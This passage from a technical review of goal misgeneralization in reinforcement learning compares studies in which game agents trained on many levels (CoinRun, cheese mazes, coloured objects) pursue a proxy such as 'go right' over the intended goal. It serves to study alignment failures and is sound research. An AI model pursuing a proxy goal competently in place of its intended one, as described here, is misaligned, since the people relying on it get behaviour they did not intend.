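A level may be distinguishing for one proxy but not for another, so $\alpha$ is defined only for a particular proxy. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" both lead to the coin in every ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two proxies with a test level whose end wall the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, while one heading right should have continued. The tested agent reached the wall 114 times and continued past it every time.

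In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. Random placement made almost every level distinguishing for any proxy based on location, so $\alpha$ was near one for those proxies. But the line was always yellow, so no level in the same training set was distinguishing for "go to the yellow object", and $\alpha$ for that proxy was exactly zero. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

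Training levels can also separate colour and shape proxies from the goal one at a time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, sometimes with a second, unrewarded object as a distractor. Suppose the goal is a red cross. A black cross as the distractor penalizes an agent that goes to the nearer cross, but not one that goes to anything red. A blue ring separates neither proxy from the goal. Their agents lost 0.1 points for nearly every step, so a ten-step detour to the wrong object lost as many points as the goal was worth. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the same detour would have lost about 1% of the goal's value. The value of $C$ at which a level counts as distinguishing therefore depends on how the designers penalize time.

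Where no training level separates colour from shape, results differ on which one agents follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the gem maze. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary and could change when only the training run's random seed changed.

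Separating one proxy from the goal can make some results worse. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses image classifiers, which can rely on shortcuts, such as a background or a watermark, as well as the feature that determines the label. In its simplified linear model, the feature and the shortcuts each have a weight, and the classifier adds the weights that point to the right answer and subtracts those that point away from it. If the real feature has weight 2, the background 2.5 and the watermark 1, then an image where only the background is misleading has a total of $2+1-2.5=0.5$, and the classifier is right. If the watermark is then randomized in training so that the classifier learns to ignore it, the total for the same image falls to $2-2.5=-0.5$, and the classifier is wrong because the watermark no longer compensates for the background.

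The worst case still improves, from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$, because a misleading watermark can no longer add to the error. Alavi proves that in this model, neutralizing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images, and that it is enough to neutralize shortcuts until the real feature outweighs the rest. Tests with deep image networks showed the same pattern, but nobody has yet established that it holds for the goals of game-playing agents.

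### Proxies that only partly match the reward

The corner and the cheese are an easy case because following the proxy earns either full reward or none. In Keys and Chests, a game Langosco and colleagues adapted from Heist, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns reward, so collecting keys is a proxy. They trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

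The strict definition, with $C=0$, works poorly here. An agent that overvalues keys will often pick one up slightly too early even in a training level. Suppose the best policy opens three chests on steps 10, 20 and 30, and a policy that overvalues keys opens each one 20 steps later. At a discount factor of 0.999, their returns are 2.94 and 2.89. The proxy lowers the return by only 2%, but the level still counts as distinguishing, so $\alpha$ might be close to one in a training set that barely discourages the proxy. A $C$ of 0.1 would exclude such levels but still include those in which collecting every key uses up the 128 steps of an episode and leaves chests unopened.

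Choosing $C$ is a judgement, and classifying a level is laborious even once $C$ is fixed. The best order for collecting keys and opening chests depends on the layout, because a short detour for a second key can be worthwhile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared 21,600 orders to find the best possible return in a single level. For $\alpha$, they counted objects instead, treating levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as non-distinguishing and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing. This misclassifies some levels. For example, a level with 10 keys counts as distinguishing even if all the keys lie on the shortest route between the chests, in which case an agent that collects every key loses nothing.

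## Why more levels of the same kind need not settle the goal

### The argument from the reward

In ordinary CoinRun, every coin is at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that just moves right loses no reward in any level. The argument that more levels of this kind cannot change this has three premises.

1. Training changes a policy only in response to the reward it earns on training levels.
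2. In every level the generator can make, a policy that is best for the proxy also earns the highest possible reward for the intended goal.
3. Any further training levels come from the same generator.

It follows that no number of further levels will make the intended goal pay better than the proxy. Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ be the training levels and $\tilde\pi$ a policy that is best for the proxy in all of them. The average return it loses by following the proxy is

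$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta_i)-V^{R}(\tilde\pi;\theta_i)\Big]=0$$

because every term in the sum is zero. Raising $N$ from 500 to 100,000 adds 99,500 more zeros.

The first premise is almost exactly true for PPO. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents a small bonus for varying their actions, but this bonus favours neither goal. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is about the generator's rules, not any particular sample of levels.

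Training on more levels discourages strategies that fail in some of them, such as jumping at a certain background. Going right does not fail in any levels of this kind, so training on four billion of them would not discourage it any more than training on 500.

### Why the agent need not learn the proxy

A policy that heads for the coin also loses nothing in any training level. Training therefore rewards it and the proxy policy equally, so the argument does not show that the agent will learn the proxy. In the general case Shah and colleagues describe, two settings of a network's parameters perform equally well in training but differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases and on random effects such as its initial weights. They acknowledge that their framework shows that both outcomes are possible but does not predict which will occur.

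We can conclude that the agent will go right only if we also assume that this kind of network, trained in this way, learns "go right" more readily than "go to the coin". Langosco and colleagues give two general reasons to expect proxies to have such an advantage. A proxy may depend on simpler features, or on features the network already tends to use. It may also be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often and so has more chances to learn from it. Going right looks simpler, because the same direction is nearly always correct, whereas an agent heading for the coin has to find a small object in the picture.

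Experiments on mazes support the idea that inductive bias determines what the reward leaves open. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes that contained a single object, with a new maze for every episode, and then tested them in mazes with two objects. The agents' choices were orderly, even though training had never rewarded a choice between objects. For each agent, the researchers fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the object pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Crosses attracted the agents most strongly, and black objects least.

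Training history also mattered, since agents that learned to reach one object and then a different one kept some preference for the features of the first. A constant supply of new mazes did not remove these preferences. However, the researchers used only one network design and one random seed per agent, and they attribute the stronger preference for shape to that type of network.

The same training procedure can also produce different goals by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training levels. When the agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem, and most still navigated as capably as before. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow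 line. A premise about inductive bias may therefore describe what usually happens but not predict what a particular agent will do.

### When distinguishing levels are rare

The zero in the equation holds only when the distinguishing share, $\alpha$, is exactly zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for small positive $\alpha$. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They allow this tolerance because training is finite and will not always find an exact optimum.

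Their Theorem 1 applies when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. In that case, some policy pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and still counts as near-optimal in training. In deployment, where a share $\beta$ of levels are $C$-distinguishing, the same policy falls short of the best possible return by more than $\beta C$.

The proof constructs such a policy. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy takes any behaviour that is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the intended goal. In every distinguishing level, it takes a behaviour that is best for the proxy but loses more than $C$ on the intended goal. Such a behaviour exists by the definition of a distinguishing level.

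Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and the best policy has an average return of 0.95 on both kinds of level. The constructed policy earns the full 0.95 in 99% of levels. Even if it earns nothing in the other 1%, its average is

$$0.99\times 0.95+0.01\times 0=0.9405$$

This is 0.0095 below the best possible average, which is well within the tolerance. Now suppose that 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and that $C$ is 0.5. The policy loses more than 0.5 in each of those levels, so it loses more than 0.45 on average across deployment. Its training loss was small only because distinguishing levels were rare in training.

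The theorem concerns the distribution that the levels come from, not the number of levels, so an agent that never sees the same level twice can still end up with the constructed policy. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they prove goal misgeneralization is possible but do not model inductive bias.

The theorem also does not imply that the agent is safe once $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The condition is based on a policy that loses everything in each distinguishing level. A policy that loses only 0.2 in each would stay within a tolerance of 0.02 until such levels made up 10% of training. Designers also cannot look up the tolerance, so they have to find by experiment the share of distinguishing levels at which a real agent changes its goal.

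The way PPO samples levels helps explain how such a policy might persist. If each round has 256 mazes, as in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and $\alpha$ is 0.01%, about 97% of rounds contain no maze with scattered cheese. The updates in those rounds don't discourage an agent from heading for the corner. In the occasional round that does penalize it, going to the corner fails in one maze but works perfectly in hundreds of others.

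Shah and colleagues describe a similar outcome in a small grid game, Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. A shield destroys the next monster to collide with the agent but earns no points. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained an agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

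Training had contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agent had eaten some apples and received points for them, and it had never received a point for a shield. But overvaluing shields barely reduced its score while monsters were around. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of the full 200. Such periods were almost absent from the short episodes, and generating more short episodes would not have supplied them.

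### What a larger sample adds

When $\alpha$ is above zero, a set of $N$ levels contains no distinguishing level with probability $(1-\alpha)^N$, as with any other rare arrangement. The table gives the results when one level in 10,000 is distinguishing.

| Training levels | Probability of no distinguishing level | Expected number | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 | 0.01% |
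| 100,000 | 0.005% | 10 | 0.01% |

A training set of 500 levels will probably contain none that distinguish the proxy from the goal, but a set of 100,000 is very unlikely to contain none. However, the expected share of distinguishing levels is the same in every row of the table. If the agent plays all its training levels equally often, ten distinguishing levels among 100,000 lower the average return of a proxy-following policy by no more than 0.01%.

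In a small training set, the share of distinguishing levels can be well above or below the generator's share, $\alpha$. If a set of 500 happens to include one distinguishing level, its share is 0.2%, twenty times $\alpha$. A larger set's share tends to be closer to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too low to change the agent's goal, drawing more levels therefore makes it more likely that the training set's share will be too low as well.

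The number of distinguishing levels could matter even when their share is adequate. At $\alpha=2\%$, an agent could memorize the 10 or so exceptions in a set of 500 levels. It might recognize each one by its background, stop at the coin there, and run to the right-hand end everywhere else. It would earn full reward in training without learning to seek the coin. A set of 100,000 levels would contain about 2,000 exceptions, and learning to seek the coin would probably be easier than memorizing them all.

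This is an inference from the CoinRun experiments on memorization. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew new levels throughout training, so neither experiment shows what happens when distinguishing levels are common as a proportion of the training levels but few in number. A direct test would hold $\alpha$ at 2%, vary $N$, and place the coin at random in unseen levels.

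### Whether exploration can separate the goals

The second premise concerns policies that follow the proxy perfectly, but agents in training make many mistakes. They try random actions and reach places that a skilled player would avoid. If the proxy and the intended goal disagree in some of those places, agents might learn the difference without any distinguishing levels.

An agent's own habits can create a misleading correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. They trained PPO agents in a T-shaped maze, where a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two goals would earn a point. Reaching the other goal subtracted a point, and every step subtracted 0.1. An agent that always takes one path after green and another after purple no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can infer the signal from its position. When they added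 ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents often went to the wrong goal. Early exploration had included many combinations of signal and position, but the agents' experience narrowed as they settled on their preferred paths.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows how wider exploration can break such a correlation without adding levels. In its example, the agent must reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at a different end of the cross. If the agent always takes the direct route, each colour goes with exactly one correct move, so the agent can respond to the colour and ignore its position. If it also visits the other ends of the cross in the same four levels, it sees every colour with every correct move, and colour no longer predicts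 the move.

The researchers' method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that it performed significantly better than ordinary training in an example of this kind but had mixed results on Procgen. The paper suggests that the exploration phase in Procgen may have been too short to reach interesting new starting points.

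Exploration cannot remove a correlation that is built into the level generator. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes generalizing to other paths through the same environment from generalizing to a changed environment. In the maze where the cheese is always in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese from every square the mouse can reach, so no amount of exploration will lead it to a square where the two goals require different moves.

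CoinRun leaves slightly more room for this objection. A clumsy agent might jump over the coin, touch the end wall and receive no reward until it turned back. Such accidents would reinforce going to the coin rather than the wall. But they can happen only near the coin, so they would not teach the agent to stop for a coin halfway through the level. They would also happen less often as the agent became more skilled.

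### Whether more levels can change what is easy to learn

More levels might still influence the goal by changing the network's features. *Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 study behind the diversity hypothesis, found that features tended to become more interpretable as the number of levels rose. A network that already detects coins reliably may learn "go to the coin" more easily than one that has memorized backgrounds.

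This seriously limits the argument. The equation shows that extra levels do not change the relative reward of the two goals, but the agent's choice between them also depends on inductive bias, whose effect may change with $N$. The direction of that change is hard to predict, because the same variety that helps a network recognize coins may also help it recognize end walls, and a network can detect an object without making it a goal. Only experiments can show whether better features are enough to change the agent's behaviour.

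Langosco and colleagues suggest a related approach of training for features whose relationship to the reward stays the same across varied environments, which might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. But in ordinary CoinRun, both the coin and the right-hand end have the same relationship to the reward in every level, so this method would have no basis for preferring the coin. It would need some environments in which one of those relationships changed.

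### Generators that separate the goals by accident

Few generators are as strict as CoinRun's, and a designer who wants $\alpha$ to be zero may not achieve it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that some layouts can put an agent that overvalues keys at a significant disadvantage, even among the Keys and Chests levels they counted as non-distinguishing. A large enough sample would include levels with such layouts, and the agent would lose some reward in them.

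How much this helps depends, as before, on how often the accidental levels occur and how much reward the agent loses in each by pursuing the proxy. A varied generator may separate some proxies from the goal often, others rarely and others never. Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds many features fixed and that designers find it hard to anticipate which ones will matter. They propose measuring what fraction of these fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when they change. This would show how often the argument applies outside games that researchers have modified to demonstrate the problem.

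### How a capability failure can become a goal failure

Langosco and colleagues give two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal only in training. They consider both easy to meet, because almost every real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The correlation is necessary because the agent earns high reward in training, so whatever goal its behaviour serves must have correlated with the rewarded one there. But the two conditions are "by no means sufficient", since an agent may still learn the intended goal when both hold. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias.

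Adding ordinary levels helps an agent's skills generalize but leaves the proxy in place, so it can turn failures of skill into goal misgeneralization. Cobbe and colleagues trained some CoinRun agents on 100 levels and others on 16,000. Suppose all these agents had learned to go right, and then played levels that were as hard as the earlier unseen ones but had the coin elsewhere. The agents trained on 100 levels would die or get stuck in about a third of the levels, so at most two thirds of their attempts could count as goal misgeneralization. For the agents trained on 16,000, the limit would be about 98%. The actual rates would be lower because the agents would sometimes touch the coin by accident.

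More skill doesn't make the result worse in this example, since missing the coin and falling into a pit both earn zero, but in other environments it can. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with two internal models, one to predict the results of its actions and one to judge how desirable those results are. Improving its predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if its judgements were systematically wrong, it would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal, so measures that usually improve generalization might be ineffective or harmful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this concern as a reason to worry about methods that make an agent's capabilities more robust without also preventing goal misgeneralization.

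The planning example is hypothetical, and PPO agents in CoinRun have no separate model that predicts the results of their actions. Skills and goals may also separate less neatly outside games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that pursuing a wrong goal may often cause capability failures too, which makes the two kinds of failure hard to tell apart in practice. Developers would be unlikely to deploy a system that failed so visibly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed on whether goal misgeneralization becomes easier or harder to address as AI systems grow more capable.

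## Agents trained on many levels that still pursued a proxy

If every training level rewards the proxy and the intended goal equally, the reward cannot determine which one an agent learns. Several teams have trained agents on many such levels, then separated the two goals in testing to see which one the agents pursued.

### CoinRun with 100,000 levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Cobbe and colleagues had found that training on 16,000 levels almost closed CoinRun's generalization gap, so memorizing levels would have helped this agent little. If its episodes were as long as those in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, it played each level about 16 times.

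The agent reliably reached the end of levels like those it had trained on. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place within reach, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Agents trained with other random seeds behaved the same way.

Langosco and colleagues used accidental hits on an invisible coin to calculate how often an agent completely indifferent to the coin would miss it and reach the end of the level. The trained agent did so less often.

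One explanation is that the coin attracted the agent slightly, perhaps when the agent was near it. But the measure counts only episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, so the rate would also fall if a coin in an unfamiliar place made the agent die or get stuck more often. Under either explanation, the agent's main tendency was to go right.

### What the critic and the actor learned

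The critic's estimates of future reward give a second measure of what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but having a coin in view made no significant difference at any stage.

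They also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Such maps are hard to read, and in some a deadly saw appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers concluded from the maps only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison of the 950 images is stronger evidence because it measures the change in the estimate itself.

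The critic seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall, but the actor did not seem to aim for it. In the test with a passable end wall, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the agent kept going.

The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value the wall. The researchers attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the two parts of the network. These may differ because the parts do different jobs. The critic predicts how soon a reward will come, and seeing the end wall is a good sign that the coin is near. The actor only has to choose a button, and in CoinRun moving right is nearly always correct. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the agent had no experience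 beyond the wall that could have brought the actor and the critic into agreement.

This makes it harder to correct the agent's goal through the critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### A maze with the cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they tested it with the cheese placed randomly, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This behavior is harder to explain as a habit and not a goal than that of the CoinRun agent, whose rule, "move right," is so simple that it can seem like a habit.

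The agent cannot reach the corner of a maze by always moving in the same direction. It often has to move left or down to get around a wall, and the route is different in each maze. The agent had therefore learned to find its way through unfamiliar mazes, as the variety of layouts encouraged, but it used this skill to reach a place rather than an object.

### CoinRun with 100 million levels

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with far more levels, using the first 99,999,999 for training and later ones for testing. They trained agents with ten random seeds, kept the version of each that earned the most reward during training, and tested it over 1,000 episodes.

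The result was the same. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agents typically ignored it and went to the end. When the researchers then made the coin invisible, the agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they must have collected about as many coins without seeing them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the agents were hitting coins by accident on their way to the end.

Their agents had access to a thousand times as many levels as the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. If adding levels of the same kind gradually led agents to pursue the coin, we would expect a thousandfold increase to have some visible effect. No such effect appeared, and the agents with more levels seem to have been, if anything, less responsive to the coin.

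This comparison is suggestive, but it is not a controlled test of level count, because the two teams also used different training methods:

- Shah and colleagues used an algorithm called V-MPO in place of PPO.
- Their network included a memory component, an LSTM, which carries information from one picture to the next. The network in the original experiment saw each picture in isolation.

Either change could have made the proxy easier to learn and hidden a benefit from the extra levels. The agents may also have played far fewer than the 100 million levels available, because an agent meets at most one new level per episode. To isolate the effect of level count, researchers would have to train the same network with the same algorithm on, say, 500, 100,000 and 100 million levels, all with the coin at the end, and then test the resulting agents with the coin moved.

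The two teams also got different results with the invisible coin. The original agent missed the coin less often than an indifferent agent would, whereas the agents in the replication did no better with a visible coin than with an invisible one. This may be partly because Langosco and colleagues counted episodes in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, while Shah and colleagues compared average rewards.

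The teams also placed the test coins differently. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. If dropping the coins left more of them directly in the agent's path, the agent would often have hit them by accident, making a weak attraction to the coin harder to detect. Both teams found that their agents mainly went to the end of the level, and they disagree only about whether a slight attraction to the coin remained.

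### Gridworlds with new levels in every batch

Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed the limit on the number of levels by generating new ones for every round of training. Their standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed random distribution. As a baseline, they trained agents with the distinguishing share, $\alpha$, set to zero.

They did this in three gridworlds, which are games played on a grid of squares. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was always in the top left corner during training and in a random place during testing. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish were together at a random place during training and apart during testing. In Keys and Chests, training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

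With $\alpha$ at zero, or approximately zero in Keys and Chests, the agents earned low reward in the test levels in all three games. They still scored well on levels like those in training, and they scored highly on the proxy in the test levels. They had therefore kept their skills and used them to pursue the wrong goal.

The gridworlds also test one possible explanation of the CoinRun results, that the agent had trouble recognizing a coin in an unfamiliar place. The gridworld agent received a set of grids, called channels, and one channel marked only the position of the cheese, so it did not have to recognize anything in a picture. The agent in Cheese in the Corner still went to the corner.

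This does not completely rule out a perception problem, because the cheese's mark had always been in the same square during training and the network had never needed to respond to it anywhere else. In Cheese on a Dish, however, the cheese appeared all over the grid during training, and the agents still went to the dish when the two were apart.

One weakness of the dish experiment is that the researchers deliberately made the proxy attractive. To produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, they marked the dish's position in six identical channels and the cheese's in only one. The experiment therefore shows that an endless supply of new levels did not overcome a strong bias towards the dish, but it does not show how often such a bias would arise without the extra channels. In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers did not bias the observations in this way.

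| Study | Game | Training levels | Algorithm | Where agents usually went in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | CoinRun | 100,000 | PPO | The right-hand end |
| Langosco and colleagues | Maze | 100,000 | PPO | The upper right corner |
| Shah and colleagues | CoinRun | About 100 million available | V-MPO | The right-hand end |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese in the Corner | New levels in every batch | PPO | The top left corner |
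| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese on a Dish | New levels in every batch | PPO | The dish |

### Detecting a coin without valuing it

*Understanding RL Vision* found coin-detecting features in an earlier CoinRun network, while Langosco and colleagues found that their critic's output did not respond to the coin. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different agents and methods. The earlier agent had a different network and trained on unlimited levels, while the later one trained on 100,000. The earlier team looked for features inside the network that responded to coins in ordinary levels, where the coin is always beside the end wall. Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's final output with and without a coin in view.

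Because of these differences, we cannot conclude that the later network also had a coin detector, or that the earlier network's critic would have responded to a coin halfway through a level. The two findings are still compatible, because a network can contain a feature that responds to coins while its final estimate depends almost entirely on the wall. To test whether better features change an agent's goal, researchers would have to confirm that a single network had a coin detector and then move the coin.

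### The yellow gem and the red line

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy was a direction or a place. Similar ambiguity can arise between two visual features of the goal itself, such as its color and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to get there.

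When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce this result, they found that objects were often missing from the pictures the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so a square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the picture erased the red line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so the agent often could not see the line it was supposedly rejecting.

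This weakens the result, but probably does not explain all of it. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random when it sees both or neither. That agent would reach the gem about 65% of the time, well short of 89%.

### How 100 agents with the same training came to differ

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game to remove these flaws. Every maze was 5 by 5 with no dead ends, and the objects were large enough to see and had pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

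The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 mazes. Even an agent that fully preferred one object would sometimes step on the other on the way. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching the preferred object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

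Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. The shape of the line had not changed, so a general preference for colour over shape could not explain the difference.

Their proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. Each picture consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red grid and the green grid. An agent can find the line using either grid, and training rewards both methods equally.

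The two methods lead to different choices in testing. A red line on a black background does not appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to the yellow gem, the only object it can detect. The agent may have no information about the line, even though its choice looks like a preference for yellow over the shape of a line. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect both objects, and its choice may depend on other things.

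To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both grids. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the account predicts. The preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line.

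Colour channels do not explain all of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red grid, and expected this to prevent goal misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, which the researchers could not explain.

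Because the random seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, these experiments do not separate the two sources of chance.

### Which features of a goal agents follow

Brown and Young studied the same kind of ambiguity with more varied objects. Their agents navigated 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze for every episode. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps and an episode lasted at most 200, so an agent trained in at least 15,000 mazes per stage, and probably many more. The goal was one of 12 objects, combining three colours with four shapes. In the runs considered here, it was the only object in the maze, so an agent would reach the same place whether it followed colour or shape.

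For testing, the researchers added another colour and two more shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers then averaged each agent's fitted preference scores over all objects that shared a feature, such as being red or being a cross.

On average, the agents followed shape more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young describe features that dominate in this way as salient. Black, the least salient feature, was also the colour of the maze walls.

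They summarized these tendencies in a mathematical model, which they fitted to the choices of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second object in the maze. In the simplest case, the model gives an object with features $\phi'$ a value proportional to its similarity to the training goal $\phi^{(g)}$:

$$\phi'\cdot M\,\phi^{(g)}$$

The entries of the matrix $M$ show how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. Suppose an agent has trained on a red cross and must choose between a blue cross, which has the right shape, and a red plus sign, which has the right colour. With the fitted values of $M$, the similarities are

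$$\text{blue cross: } 7.9 \qquad\qquad \text{red plus: } 3.7$$

and the model predicts that the agent will usually follow shape. For an agent trained on a red diamond, the corresponding choice is between a blue diamond and a red plus sign:

$$\text{blue diamond: } 3.6 \qquad\qquad \text{red plus: } 6.4$$

Now the model predicts that the agent will usually follow colour. The two agents have the same kind of network and training, and only the shape of the goal differs.

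The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. When agents learned to reach one object and then a second, the first sometimes interfered with what they learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Its existing preference for red was enough to lead it to the cross, so training put little pressure on it to learn the new shape.

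Reversing the order of the two goals could substantially change the agent's final preferences when the goals shared a feature in this way, but had no strong effect when they didn't. Across the data as a whole, the effect of order was small, and what an agent had learned to reach earlier mattered more than exactly when it had learned it. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages fitted almost as well, while a version that ignored everything except the last stage fitted much worse.

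### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed their agents' choices mainly to colour, whereas Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more. Both teams used convolutional networks, which earlier research had found to favour shape, so the type of network cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The choice of colours probably matters more. A yellow goal appears in two of the three colour grids, red and green, while a red line on a black background appears only in the red grid. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see the red line, whatever its shape. Brown and Young used red, blue and green objects, each with colour in only one grid, and black objects. Their floors cannot have been black, since the black objects would have been invisible.

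If the floor was white or nearly white, red and blue objects would both appear as dark patches in the green grid. A network that relied on this grid could not distinguish a red cross from a blue one, so it would follow shape. Neither team tested this explanation, but one result from Ramanauskas and Şimşek gives it some support. On a grey background, where lines of every colour showed up in all three grids, the difference between the tests with red and green lines disappeared.

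The choice of shapes may also have contributed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used only a line and a gem, and Brown and Young did not train any agents to reach a line. In Brown and Young's experiments, the cross usually outweighed colour but the diamond did not, so an experiment with only one or two shapes could easily find that shape outweighs colour or that it doesn't.

Brown and Young used one seed for each sequence of goals, so unlike Ramanauskas and Şimşek, they could not directly measure how much their results varied by chance. Their averages across many agents are more reliable than the results for any single agent. For example, the agent trained on a red diamond might have preferred diamonds if trained with another seed.

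## What happens when goal placement changes and the number of levels does not

### Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels

The CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin had never lost reward by doing so in training. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents that sometimes lost reward this way. They varied how often the generator placed the coin randomly and kept the rest of the training the same, giving each agent 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. Any difference between these agents therefore comes from the coin's placement or from chance.

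Moving the coin in 2% of the 100,000 levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level. This was the smallest share tested, and moving the coin in more levels reduced these failures further.

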